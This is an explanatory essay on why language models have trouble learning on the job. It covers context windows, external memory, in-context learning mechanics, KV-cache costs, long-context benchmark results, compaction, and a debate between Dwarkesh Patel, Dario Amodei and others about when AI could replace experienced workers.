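# Why AI systems struggle to learn on the job, and whether coding agents show a way around it

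## What learning on the job requires of a person and of a language model

Learning on the job means getting better at work by doing it. Someone makes a mistake, hears about it or notices it, and handles the next case differently. After some months, a new employee usually needs far less correction than in the first week. AI researchers call the same ability in machines continual learning, which means learning from a stream of experience while keeping earlier knowledge. The language models that companies now use start out good at many tasks, but in ordinary use a model mostly begins each new task with the same abilities it had at the start of the last one. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in an essay on how soon AI might do most office work,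 treats that gap as a large part of why he still hires people for tasks a model can partly do.

### Models, sessions and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating these steps hundreds or thousands of times to produce a long answer.

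What the model computes depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of its network influences the others. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them. In the longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Developers then adjust the weights further, often using people's ratings of the model's answers. The weights normally stay fixed after the model is released, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them.

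A model with fixed weights can use new information only if it is in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once. This includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or files, and the model's own earlier replies. The window is measured in tokens. Several models accept between one and two million, and Transformer puts two million at about 25 novels. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by what is in its context window, with no change to its weights. For instance, a model shown three invoices sorted by a firm's unusual rules will often sort the fourth the same way.

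A session is one continuous run of work with a model, from an empty start to the point where the software discards its text. For a chatbot, it is roughly one conversation. According to the documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, each session "begins with a fresh context window". If the text outgrows the window, the software can replace it with a shorter summary and carry on, which engineers call compaction.

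Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model's output can be a command, such as one to open a file or query a database. Ordinary software around the model, which researchers call the harness, carries out the command and puts the result into the context window, and then the model runs again with that result in view. A coding agent is an agent whose tools let it read, edit and run software. It works on a codebase, which is all the files of a software project, with their tests, documents and history of changes. The harness matters here because it can save information from one session and load it into the next without changing the model's weights.

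### From a mistake to a better habit

In the first of two invented cases, a podcast host tells the editor that the opening of an episode is too slow. The editor recuts it, which is only following an instruction. The editor has learned something if, the following week, they avoid a slow opening in an episode with a different guest without anyone mentioning it.

In the other case, a coding agent is tidying the program behind an online shop. The program requests current prices from a supplier and keeps copies in a store called a cache for fifteen minutes before requesting them again. A new request takes a fraction of a second and fifteen-minute-old prices may be wrong, so the cache looks odd and the agent deletes it. A few hours later the supplier, which limits how many requests each customer may send, starts refusing the shop's requests. The lesson is that the cache has to stay because of this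 limit.

Dwarkesh's essay has similar examples of both cases. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience responded to. Claude Code would often undo an optimization that it had worked out with him, because the summary produced at compaction had left out the explanation.

Turning the complaint into a better habit takes five steps: receiving feedback or noticing a failure, working out the cause, storing the lesson, recalling it when it applies again, and revising it when it becomes outdated.

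*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) distinguishes feedback that only says whether the work succeeded or failed from a correction, which includes the right answer. People get both at work, as when a customer confirms that a problem has gone away or a colleague rewrites a draft before sending it. They also supply much of their own feedback. Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply printed under Dwarkesh's essay, guesses that most human learning at work comes from noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting after very few cases. Greenblatt thinks current AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each case, but sees both as differences of degree that are shrinking.

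Working out the cause of a failure can be hard. "Too slow" might refer to the music, the introduction, the guest's throat-clearing or the host's first question, and each calls for a different cut. In the cache example, requests are refused hours after the deletion, perhaps in a part of the program the agent never opened. Tablan and colleagues built this difficulty into an experiment in which agents dealt with simulated bank customers. When an agent was told only that it had failed, it could record what to avoid but could not assert a correct action, because it had no way to check one. When the agent also received a correction, software compared the verified actions with those the agent had taken and marked the differences, so the agent did not have to guess.

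Then someone or something has to store the lesson at a useful level of generality. "Trim the opening of episode 212" is too specific to apply again, and "make everything faster" is so general that it will ruin the parts that ought to be slow. Some of what the host meant may also be tacit knowledge, which a worker uses but has not written down and may be unable to state. A complete recording of every past job doesn't solve this. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in agents, argues that an agent will keep repeating trial and error unless it turns such records into knowledge it can reuse. It also cites research in which agents got worse when their memory grew without limit, because errors spread through it.

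Recall depends on a cue, which a task may not provide. Next week's raw recording won't be labelled "slow opening", and an agent tidying a file has no particular reason to look up a supplier's rules. The memory software that Tablan and colleagues tested addresses this by storing each lesson with a question that a future agent might ask in the middle of a task, but the agent still has to decide to search.

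Lessons can also become outdated. If the supplier drops its limit, the cache really is a source of wrong prices, and an agent that still defends it because of the old limit is making a mistake. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to decide which beliefs are outdated when something in the world changes. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. Agents answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, working out as they go what its cryptic table names mean and how it records prices. Halfway through, the table names and column formats change, so some of what the agents learned is now false. A common failure was that systems held on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

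### Where a model can keep a lesson

A person stores what they learn mostly in their own memory, with some help from notebooks. There are several places where a language model could store what it learns, and they differ enough that it is useful to distinguish them.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, gives a compact way to write the problem down. Let θₙ stand for the model's weights after n rounds of learning, sₙ for whatever the harness has saved outside the weights, and eₙ for the latest experience, including any feedback. A learning rule Uₙ turns these into an updated pair:

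(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

With fixed weights, θₙ₊₁ equals θₙ, and whatever the system learns has to go into s.

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sorts the places where a lesson can be stored into three layers. The weights are the innermost layer, external memory (information kept outside the model that it can read when needed) is the middle one, and the context window is the outermost. With each layer outward, a lesson becomes easier to write and easier for a person to inspect, but recall becomes less dependable and there is less room for lessons.

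External memory includes both notes about the work and the work itself. Someone has to write a note and something has to fetch it later, whereas the work is already there when the next job starts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes a version of this in agents that operate web applications, where whatever one step leaves behind becomes part of the task at the next. What is learned can therefore be kept in four places, which are the session's text, written notes, the weights, and the work product.

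The host's complaint about the slow opening could be kept in the session's text, in a written note, or in the model's weights. In the session's text, it can shape every further cut the model proposes until the session ends. As a note, it might read "start on the guest's most surprising claim". A memory system, which is software that saves notes from past sessions and puts some of them into later ones, could supply that note each week. To put the complaint into the weights, a developer would train the model on examples of slow openings and their improved versions, but a single complaint provides little training material. The finished episode contains the better opening, but not the rejected version or the reason the host rejected it.

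The lesson about the price cache lasts in the session's text until the session ends, or until a compaction drops the reason for the cache. A note could record that the cache must stay because the supplier limits requests. Anthropic's documentation recommends writing such a note when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, and warns that if two notes contradict each other, the model may follow either one. Training the weights seems an odd way to keep a fact about one supplier, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. In the work product, a programmer or the agent can explain the reason in a comment beside the cache, where the next agent to open the file will find it. They can also add a test that fails if the program sends too many requests.

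### Telling durable learning from talent and from recall

Durable learning is improvement from experience that lasts into later sessions without anyone supplying the same information again. A note that the harness loads automatically can qualify, but a complaint that a host has to paste into every new session does not. Extra computation doesn't qualify either, because, as Hou and colleagues point out, letting a model try many answers to one question may improve that answer but usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards.

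Sources disagree about whether a model with good notes is learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and compares a chatbot that consults saved facts about its user to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Continual Learning Exam* counts changes to either the weights or the saved material. An employer has less reason to care about the definition than about whether next month's work is better, and whether notes are enough for that has to be measured.

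A measure of learning on the job has to separate improvement from initial ability, since a brilliant new editor may outperform a mediocre one who has improved for a year. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice on the same tasks. In the stateful run, the system keeps what it gathered on earlier tasks, and in the stateless run, it starts every task afresh. The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score. A system that scores 80 in both runs has a gain of zero, while one that scores 30 in the stateless run and 50 in the stateful run has a gain of 20, even though it still performs worse. A gain alone does not show that the learning lasts, because a system can achieve one by keeping everything in one very long session.

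Remembering facts is also different from learning on the job. Many tests of AI memory consist of questions about earlier conversations, and a model could report exactly what the host said about last month's opening and still deliver another slow one. *Continual Learning Exam* bases its tasks on five kinds of knowledge that carry over from one assignment to the next, only part of which a quiz can check: skill with tools, information and files from earlier work, strategies and known pitfalls, the preferences of the people involved, and the rules of the profession.

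Transformer observes that language models took over software engineering without being able to update their own weights. This raises two questions. The first is how well each of the four places keeps a lesson, judged by whether later work improves. The second is whether coding agents succeed because a codebase serves as their memory and, if so, whether other jobs could be given a similar memory.

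## How a lack of durable learning limits which jobs can be handed over

An employer can put up with a worker who never improves if the worker starts out good enough, or if the job requires little that only practice can teach. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that most office jobs meet neither condition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The essay drew replies from several people who build AI or write about it.

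### The argument from a podcast

Patel started from his own business, where he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools that used language models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips to post online and help him write essays passage by passage. These are short, self-contained jobs that take in text and produce text, so they ought to suit a language model unusually well. He rated the models 5 out of 10 on them, based on his own impression rather than a formal test.

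Many new employees would also rate a 5, but Patel was troubled that he had no way to raise the model's score. He found that rewriting its instructions produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in people. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence.

He compared the situation to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. Nobody would learn the saxophone from reading the notes, however much the teacher refined them.

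AI developers can use reinforcement learning to teach a model a skill. The model attempts practice tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. But someone has to build the practice tasks and the scoring for each skill, which nobody had to do for Patel's editors.

So Patel went on paying a person to rewrite transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model of the time, could technically do it. He then extended his argument to the economy. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had said on the podcast that white-collar work would probably be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because companies could collect enough data on each task. Patel answered that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. Models would take over many tasks, he argued,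 but they couldn't build up the context that makes someone an employee. He offered no calculation for the 25%, which is best read as expressing how much he thinks tasks and jobs differ.

### When a worse beginner is the better choice

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose an AI assistant keeps nothing from its manager's corrections, so every task it does needs 10 minutes of correction. A new hire's first task needs 40 minutes. Even an experienced hire needs 2 minutes per task, and the time above those 2 minutes shrinks by 10% with each task. The hire's second task therefore needs 2 + 38 × 0.9 = 36.2 minutes of correction, and task n needs 2 + 38 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Over the first n tasks, the manager spends 2n + 380 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) minutes correcting the hire and 10n minutes correcting the assistant.

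| Task | Correcting the hire on this task (minutes) | Total so far, hire | Total so far, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 16 | 9.8 | 342 | 160 |
| 47 | 2.3 | 471 | 470 |
| 48 | 2.3 | 474 | 480 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 580 | 1,000 |

From task 16 on, the hire needs less correction per task than the assistant. But by then the manager has spent about three more hours on the hire, and the manager's total time on the hire becomes lower than on the assistant only at task 48. The 380 in the formula is the total teaching time in minutes. A trained hire saves 8 minutes a task, so recovering that time takes 380 / 8 = 47.5 tasks.

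Jobs of this kind consist of similar tasks, done for the same people, to standards that nobody has fully written down. Examples include editing a weekly podcast, managing an executive's calendar, and preparing reports for a client with firm and slightly odd tastes. For a single translation or a one-time clean-up of a customer list, only the first row of the table applies, and the assistant is clearly the better choice. A manual that settles every case also removes most of the hire's advantage, because the assistant can read it at the start of each session and little is left to learn through practice. If a firm's employees usually leave before task 48, the firm never recovers the time it spent teaching them.

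The calculation leaves out pay, and a salary usually costs much more than a model. It also assumes that ten minutes of correction makes the assistant's work as good as the hire's, but for some work no amount of correction is enough.

Starting ability can make up for a lack of learning. If the assistant needed 5 minutes of correction instead of 10, the hire's total would not fall below the assistant's until task 127. At 2 minutes, it never would. A better model can therefore take over a job without learning anything on it, and models do get better. By February 2026, Patel rated them at perhaps 7 out of 10 for choosing clips from a transcript, though he was still hiring people for the work. That improvement came from the companies that train the models, and his own corrections contributed nothing.

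### Whether users could supply the experience themselves

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) that Patel had given up too early. Patel had reported that a model helping with an essay gave bad suggestions for about four paragraphs, then started to give good ones after he had rewritten each paragraph. Mowshowitz suggested that if a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to convey Patel's style, he could collect a good set of them and put it into the context window at the start of every session. He also suggested memory features and occasional further training. He didn't accept Patel's saxophone comparison, because a model's user can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as they like, and can give that student tools and a million words of notes.

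Mowshowitz also complains that far more effort goes into training people than into training the models they are compared with. Some employees cost their firm more than they bring in for years. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency, which runs at a loss. He cites an estimate from Claude Opus, which he finds reasonable, that people spend an hour learning for every two hours working, and that a little less than half of that learning happens on the job. A hundred hours spread across several tools is little time by comparison. Nobody knows how much a model could do for Patel's podcast if someone trained it as patiently as they would train a junior editor.

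Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a similar case in 2025. He called the difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", because he knew of no one who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model could easily read. By one model's estimate, everything he had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit into an existing context window, but he said he had never tried putting it into one.

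That admission is typical of the exchange. Mowshowitz and Lambert described things that ought to work, and Patel described tools that hadn't worked for him, but none of them compared the same model with and without carefully chosen examples. The proposal is most convincing for preferences that show up in finished work, such as a writer's style. It is less convincing for the part of an editor's job that involves noticing change. If the audience tires of a certain kind of opening, someone has to spot that and update the examples, and the hours they spend on it should be counted in the assistant's column of the table.

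### Whether learning is what holds models back

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's essay but disputed its claim that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from how people learn. In his reply, he imagines training a model on a colleague's comments and the model's own judgement of its work. For now, a model would learn less well this way than a person would, because models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each case. If a model overrated its own clips and was trained on those ratings, it would learn to choose more clips like them. A podcast also produces only a few episodes a month, so an editor has to learn a lot from each.

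Greenblatt thought developers could partly make up for these shortcomings by using more computation, and more data than any person sees. For the podcast tasks, he guessed that simple further training with a little reinforcement learning would have been enough. He thought no company was selling that as an easy feature because there were easier improvements to make elsewhere.

He also doubted that learning was the main limit on most useful work. In software engineering, the models of mid-2025 couldn't match people who had three hours for a task, and Greenblatt attributed this mostly to the models being poor agents or getting confused. Because these failures appear within hours, they are a more urgent problem than a failure to improve over months.

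Those other weaknesses have since become much smaller. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (late November 2026), Patel said that OpenAI's GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". If general confusion were what kept models from editing a podcast, a model that can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics should be able to do it. This fits Greenblatt's view as well as Patel's, since Greenblatt had allowed that learning might be the limit on the podcast tasks. It also suggests that this limit will matter in more jobs as models get better at everything else.

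### Slow learning or slow adoption

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with Patel more broadly in their February 2026 conversation, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that training on a wide range of material already gives models more knowledge than any employee brings to a job, and thought this alone might make them better than people at everything. In-context learning, he said, adds something like learning on the job, though "a little weaker and a little short term". He pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thought broad training and in-context learning together would get AI most of the way to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and was certain they were enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue.

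Patel asked about a video editor with six months' experience. Amodei answered that an AI system would prepare for the job by looking through the earlier interviews, the public's comments on them and the history of past edits, and by putting questions to Patel and his staff. It would then start editing. He thought limited skill at operating a computer was holding this back. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software, scores had risen from around 15% to between 65% and 70% in a little over a year.

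Patel replied that many of the tasks he still gave to people involved only text, so being able to operate a computer perfectly would not help a model do them. Amodei said that in programming, users of Claude Code rarely complained that the model lacked a year's experience at their company. Patel objected that a codebase already records much of what a newcomer would have to learn.

They also disagreed about why companies had not adopted AI faster. Amodei pointed to the steps a large company has to take to adopt even a tool as easy to install as Claude Code. Its legal, security and compliance staff have to approve it. Its leaders have to understand why they should spend perhaps 50 million dollars, explain the decision to the managers below them, and plan how 3,000 developers will start using the tool. An individual programmer can start the same day. Anthropic's revenue had still grown about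 tenfold a year, to between 9 and 10 billion dollars in 2025, which Amodei took as evidence that adoption was fast but not instant.

Patel considered slow adoption an excuse people used whenever a model couldn't do something. Hiring a person is harder than installing software, because the employer can't be sure whom they are getting and the new employee needs weeks to get oriented. A model can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who finds one that works well can make as many copies as they want. Yet firms hire people all the time and pay them more than $50 trillion a year. If models could do the same work, Patel argued, firms would hire them more readily than people.

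Patel's comparison with hiring is a good one, but it is weaker evidence than he wants, because companies have had personnel departments, contracts and probation periods for generations, while most are still working out who should approve an AI agent and who answers for its mistakes. Anthropic's revenue is also inconclusive evidence. In 2025 it was about one five-thousandth of Patel's figure for the world's wage bill, but software normally sells for far less than the labour it replaces, so some of that gap would exist even if the models were excellent. Patel's own experience is stronger evidence. He likes AI, had put in years of effort and runs a small firm with no legal department to persuade, yet he still could not hand over the job. Slow procurement can't explain that, although it may well explain much of the delay at a bank.

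### Forecasts

People who predict when AI will learn on the job often have different achievements in mind. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar job. An AI video editor, for example, would after six months understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He expected a flawed early version well before then. He also gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to prepare a small firm's taxes from start to finish, a week-long job that doesn't depend on months of learning. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet that both abilities would come sooner.

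Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, commented under the essay that he saw a 50% chance of this kind of learning arriving by the end of 2028. He expected that once AI systems could program better than any person, they would speed up AI research so much that an advance that looked due in 2032 would arrive within months.

Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. In January 2026, Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. The same article quotes Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject. Liu thought a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training material from new experiences, work out for itself what problem it was solving, and then absorb the result without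 overwriting older knowledge. Nobody had demonstrated such a system. Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years after the first real progress, according to a published summary of his December 2025 video essay *What are we scaling?*

With a few weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong by any standard an employer would use, though "satisfying" is vague enough to argue about. Amodei's could still come true. In February 2026 he predicted that an AI editor as good as a person with six months in the job was one to three years away, but called this a hunch at about even odds. Seven months later, Patel had handed over a small part of the work, but his editor still made the cut. A sponsor's message accompanying *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes an AI agent that, when the editor posts a rough cut,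 matches Patel's notes to the moments in the transcript that they refer to.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics changed his mind. In about three years, AI had gone from getting four-digit sums wrong to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks the persistent trial and error that worked in mathematics can also work in much of AI research, because a laboratory can measure whether a new method trains a better model.

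In the November discussion of objections, Patel repeated that models still lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He expects automated research to supply those abilities by fitting as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year. Kokotajlo had made a similar argument under Patel's essay seventeen months earlier. The best experts in most fields keep learning from their work, so the new forecast implies an AI that can learn an editor's job by about 2030. Patel had earlier given even odds of this by 2032.

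For this to happen, researchers, human or artificial, need a way to tell whether a new method learns better. Patel suggests measuring how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, which people do far more quickly than current AI. But a method that does well on games could still leave the editor's problem unsolved, because there is no score for matching a podcast host's taste, as there is for playing a game.

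Lambert doubts that faster research will change models that deeply. He wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), a month before Patel's essay, that AI would soon be superhuman at the engineering side of research and make experiments far easier to run, without making models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks models may not need to change that much. His 2025 essay predicted that better-organised context would produce something that feels like rapid adaptation by about 2027, without a new kind of model.

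## How a model adapts within a session and what is lost when it ends

The paragraphs Patel rewrote led the model to make better suggestions without changing its weights. The improvement came from attention, the part of the network that lets earlier text affect how the model processes later text.

### How earlier text changes the output

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. A typical layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's list by three grids of weights, which gives three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much one token influences another, and values carry the information that passes between them. The software stores the keys and values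 so that later tokens can use them.

For the token at position i, a head computes

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Both sums run from the first token up to position i, with j and m as counters. The current token's query is qᵢ, and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a high score when a query and a key match. The head size, d, is the length of each query and key. Dividing by its square root stops scores from growing just because the lists are long. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of the score, so high scores count for much more than low ones. Dividing by the total gives shares aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the output oᵢ is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. If three tokens score 3, 1 and 0, they get about 84%, 11%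 and 4% of the weight.

Suppose a firm files invoices from Dutch suppliers under "transport", and the context window contains three invoices labelled this way. When the model labels a fourth, its queries match keys from the earlier invoices, and the corresponding values feed into the output and make "transport" a more probable next token. Without those examples, the same weights would produce a more ordinary label. A user's correction also adds keys and values that later queries can use, but it stops having any effect once the software removes them.

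### Why this resembles learning

Researchers understand fairly well how a model copies a label. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, these heads make B more probable when A appears again. A head in an early layer adds information to each token about the token before it. When A reappears, a head in a later layer uses this information to find the B that followed A, and copies it. In the models the team studied, induction heads formed during a short stretch of training in which in-context learning also improved abruptly. Disabling the heads in small models weakened in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time.

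Other researchers compare attention with training. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) summarises their view that a model processing its context carries out something like gradient descent, the method by which training adjusts weights step by step to reduce errors. The result exists only in the network's temporary activity.

*Learning without training* (2025) makes the comparison exact for a simplified part of a transformer. Let A(x) be the attention output for a token x without any context, A(C, x) the output with the context C, and W the weights that multiply this output next. With the context, the network computes W A(C, x). It would get the same result without the context if its weights were W + ΔW, where

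ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of A(x). For example, with single numbers in place of lists, if the weight is 3 and the context raises the attention output from 2 to 2.5, the product is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. A weight of 3.75 would give the same product with the original output of 2, but the weight stored in the model stays at 3. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every token position and to later layers, and confirmed it on simple tasks of fitting a line to data.

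The equivalence holds for any context, including a misleading one, so it doesn't by itself explain why models usually draw sensible conclusions from examples. The implied weight change also depends on x, so the same context corresponds to slightly different weights at each token. Methods that actually alter the weights during use, such as test-time training, make a change that can remain after the text is gone.

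### The memory a long session takes up

Storing keys and values takes memory. The number of bytes per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Engineers call the store of keys and values for a session's tokens the KV cache. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Alibaba released in 2025, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. It has 94 layers, 4 key-value heads per layer and a head size of 128. Each head stores one key and one value per token. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes, and a million tokens take about 193 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache for a single session of that length would fill two chips and part of a third, before counting the model's weights.

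The figure already reflects a large memory saving, because each group of 16 query heads shares one set of keys and values. If each of the model's 64 query heads per layer had its own set, a million tokens would take about 3 terabytes. DeepSeek's V3 model stores a compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers instead of full keys and values, so a million tokens take about 70 gigabytes.

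Other designs limit how much earlier text some layers can use. According to *Primers • Gemma 4*, Google's Gemma 4 mixes layers that use the whole context with layers that use only nearby tokens. If 78 of the Qwen model's 94 layers kept just the latest 1,000 tokens, its million-token store would shrink from 193 to about 33 gigabytes. Those 78 layers would then get information from much earlier text mainly through the other 16. The limited layers also save computing time. With full attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

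Users pay for some of this rereading. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from a company that resells access to OpenAI's model, lists $10 per million tokens of new input and $1 per million for input the provider has already processed and kept. At those prices, rereading 500,000 tokens in an agent's context window costs 50 cents per step, or $100 over 200 steps.

### How accuracy changes as the window fills

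The largest AI companies now all offer context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's documentation for *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, up to 922,000 of them for input. Claude Fable 5.1 has a million, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Google Cloud's *Long context* lists a million as standard for Gemini and advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)".

How well a model uses that much text depends on the task. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. In the retrieval test, a model has to find and connect eight related items scattered through a long text. In the test of in-context learning, the window is full of labelled examples and the model has to label a new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score averaged 85.0 across lengths up to 128,000 tokens but only 49.7 across lengths up to a million, so Google's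 99% presumably refers to an easier kind of search. Yet its score for learning from examples averaged 98.3 over the whole range.

A likely reason is that hundreds of labelled examples repeat the same lesson, so the model doesn't need to find any particular one. If so, a model in a long session should retain a podcast host's taste, which shows in many edits, better than a supplier's request limit that was mentioned only once.

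Including the longer texts lowered the overall score by an average of 24.3% across all 26 models. The score fell by 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 60.5% for GLM-4.7. Some of these losses come from small context windows, because the researchers cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model.

In June 2026, Anthropic published results on GraphWalks, a test that fills the model's context window with a network of linked points. The model has to list either all the points a given number of links away from a starting point, or all those that link directly to it. Scores are out of 100, and both omissions and wrong points lower them.

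| Model | Points at a distance, 256K tokens | Points at a distance, 1M | Direct links, 256K | Direct links, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

Every model did worse at a million tokens, but Mythos 5 had almost no trouble with the easier task. The drop within each row is more reliable than the gap between companies, because Anthropic took the GPT-5.5 figures from OpenAI and corrected a scoring ambiguity for its own models.

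Simple retrieval has since improved further. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-item test on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to one million.

Harder questions cause trouble at much shorter lengths. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well with about 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers made the tasks harder. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made least use of evidence near the middle of the text, even in texts of 16,000 tokens or less. Weaker models also make things up more. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured a median loss of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens across 26 models. When asked about things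 that weren't in the documents, Llama 3.3 70B made up answers 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% of the time at 128,000.

### Whether longer windows could replace months of experience

Amodei thinks longer contexts are one way to give models something like learning on the job. In the February conversation that Patel published, Amodei called lengthening the context "an engineering and inference problem". A company has to train a model on longer texts and then find room on its chips for the stored keys and values. He suggested that accuracy falls when a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones.

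Patel was doubtful because context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo but had then, as he saw it, stayed in the same range for about two years. Users also reported that models got worse well before a long window was full. He wondered why Amodei expected windows of 10 or 100 million tokens, which six months of experience might need. He also asked whether training on longer texts would mean training on fewer of them with the same computing budget.

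The results for GPT-6 Astra support Amodei on accuracy, at least for retrieval. But the available context windows are still around a million tokens, and a busy agent can use that up quickly. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that a single run of some long coding tests produces several hundred thousand tokens. An agent that produced half a million tokens a day would reach 62.5 million in 125 working days. The Qwen model would need 12 terabytes to hold their keys and values, the memory of 150 H100 chips, and even DeepSeek's compression would only reduce that to 4.4 terabytes. Amodei may well be right that this is an engineering problem, but for now it would be very expensive to store that much context so that an agent can remember how one client likes a podcast edited.

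### How compaction loses the reason for a decision

When a session gets long, the software usually shortens it, a process called compaction. Salle and colleagues found that coding tools typically start compaction when the context window is 90–95% full. *Slipstream* (2026) describes agent systems that start well before that to avoid losing accuracy in long contexts.

Suppose a coding agent is tidying the online shop's program and proposes deleting the price cache. The programmer replies that it has to stay because the supplier limits requests, and the work continues for several hours. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes how the model writes a summary of the session once the remaining space in its context window falls below a threshold. The harness then builds a new context from that summary and a few of the most recent exchanges, and the agent continues from there. The programmer's reply and its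 keys and values are no longer in the window.

The summary might contain the line "price cache kept at 15 minutes; next, simplify the pricing code", which is accurate and enough for the agent to continue. An hour later, the agent opens the pricing code and finds a delay that makes prices out of date. Because it plans to simplify the code and no longer has any reason to leave the delay alone, it deletes the cache. Patel described the same failure when he complained that Claude Code undid optimizations after compaction.

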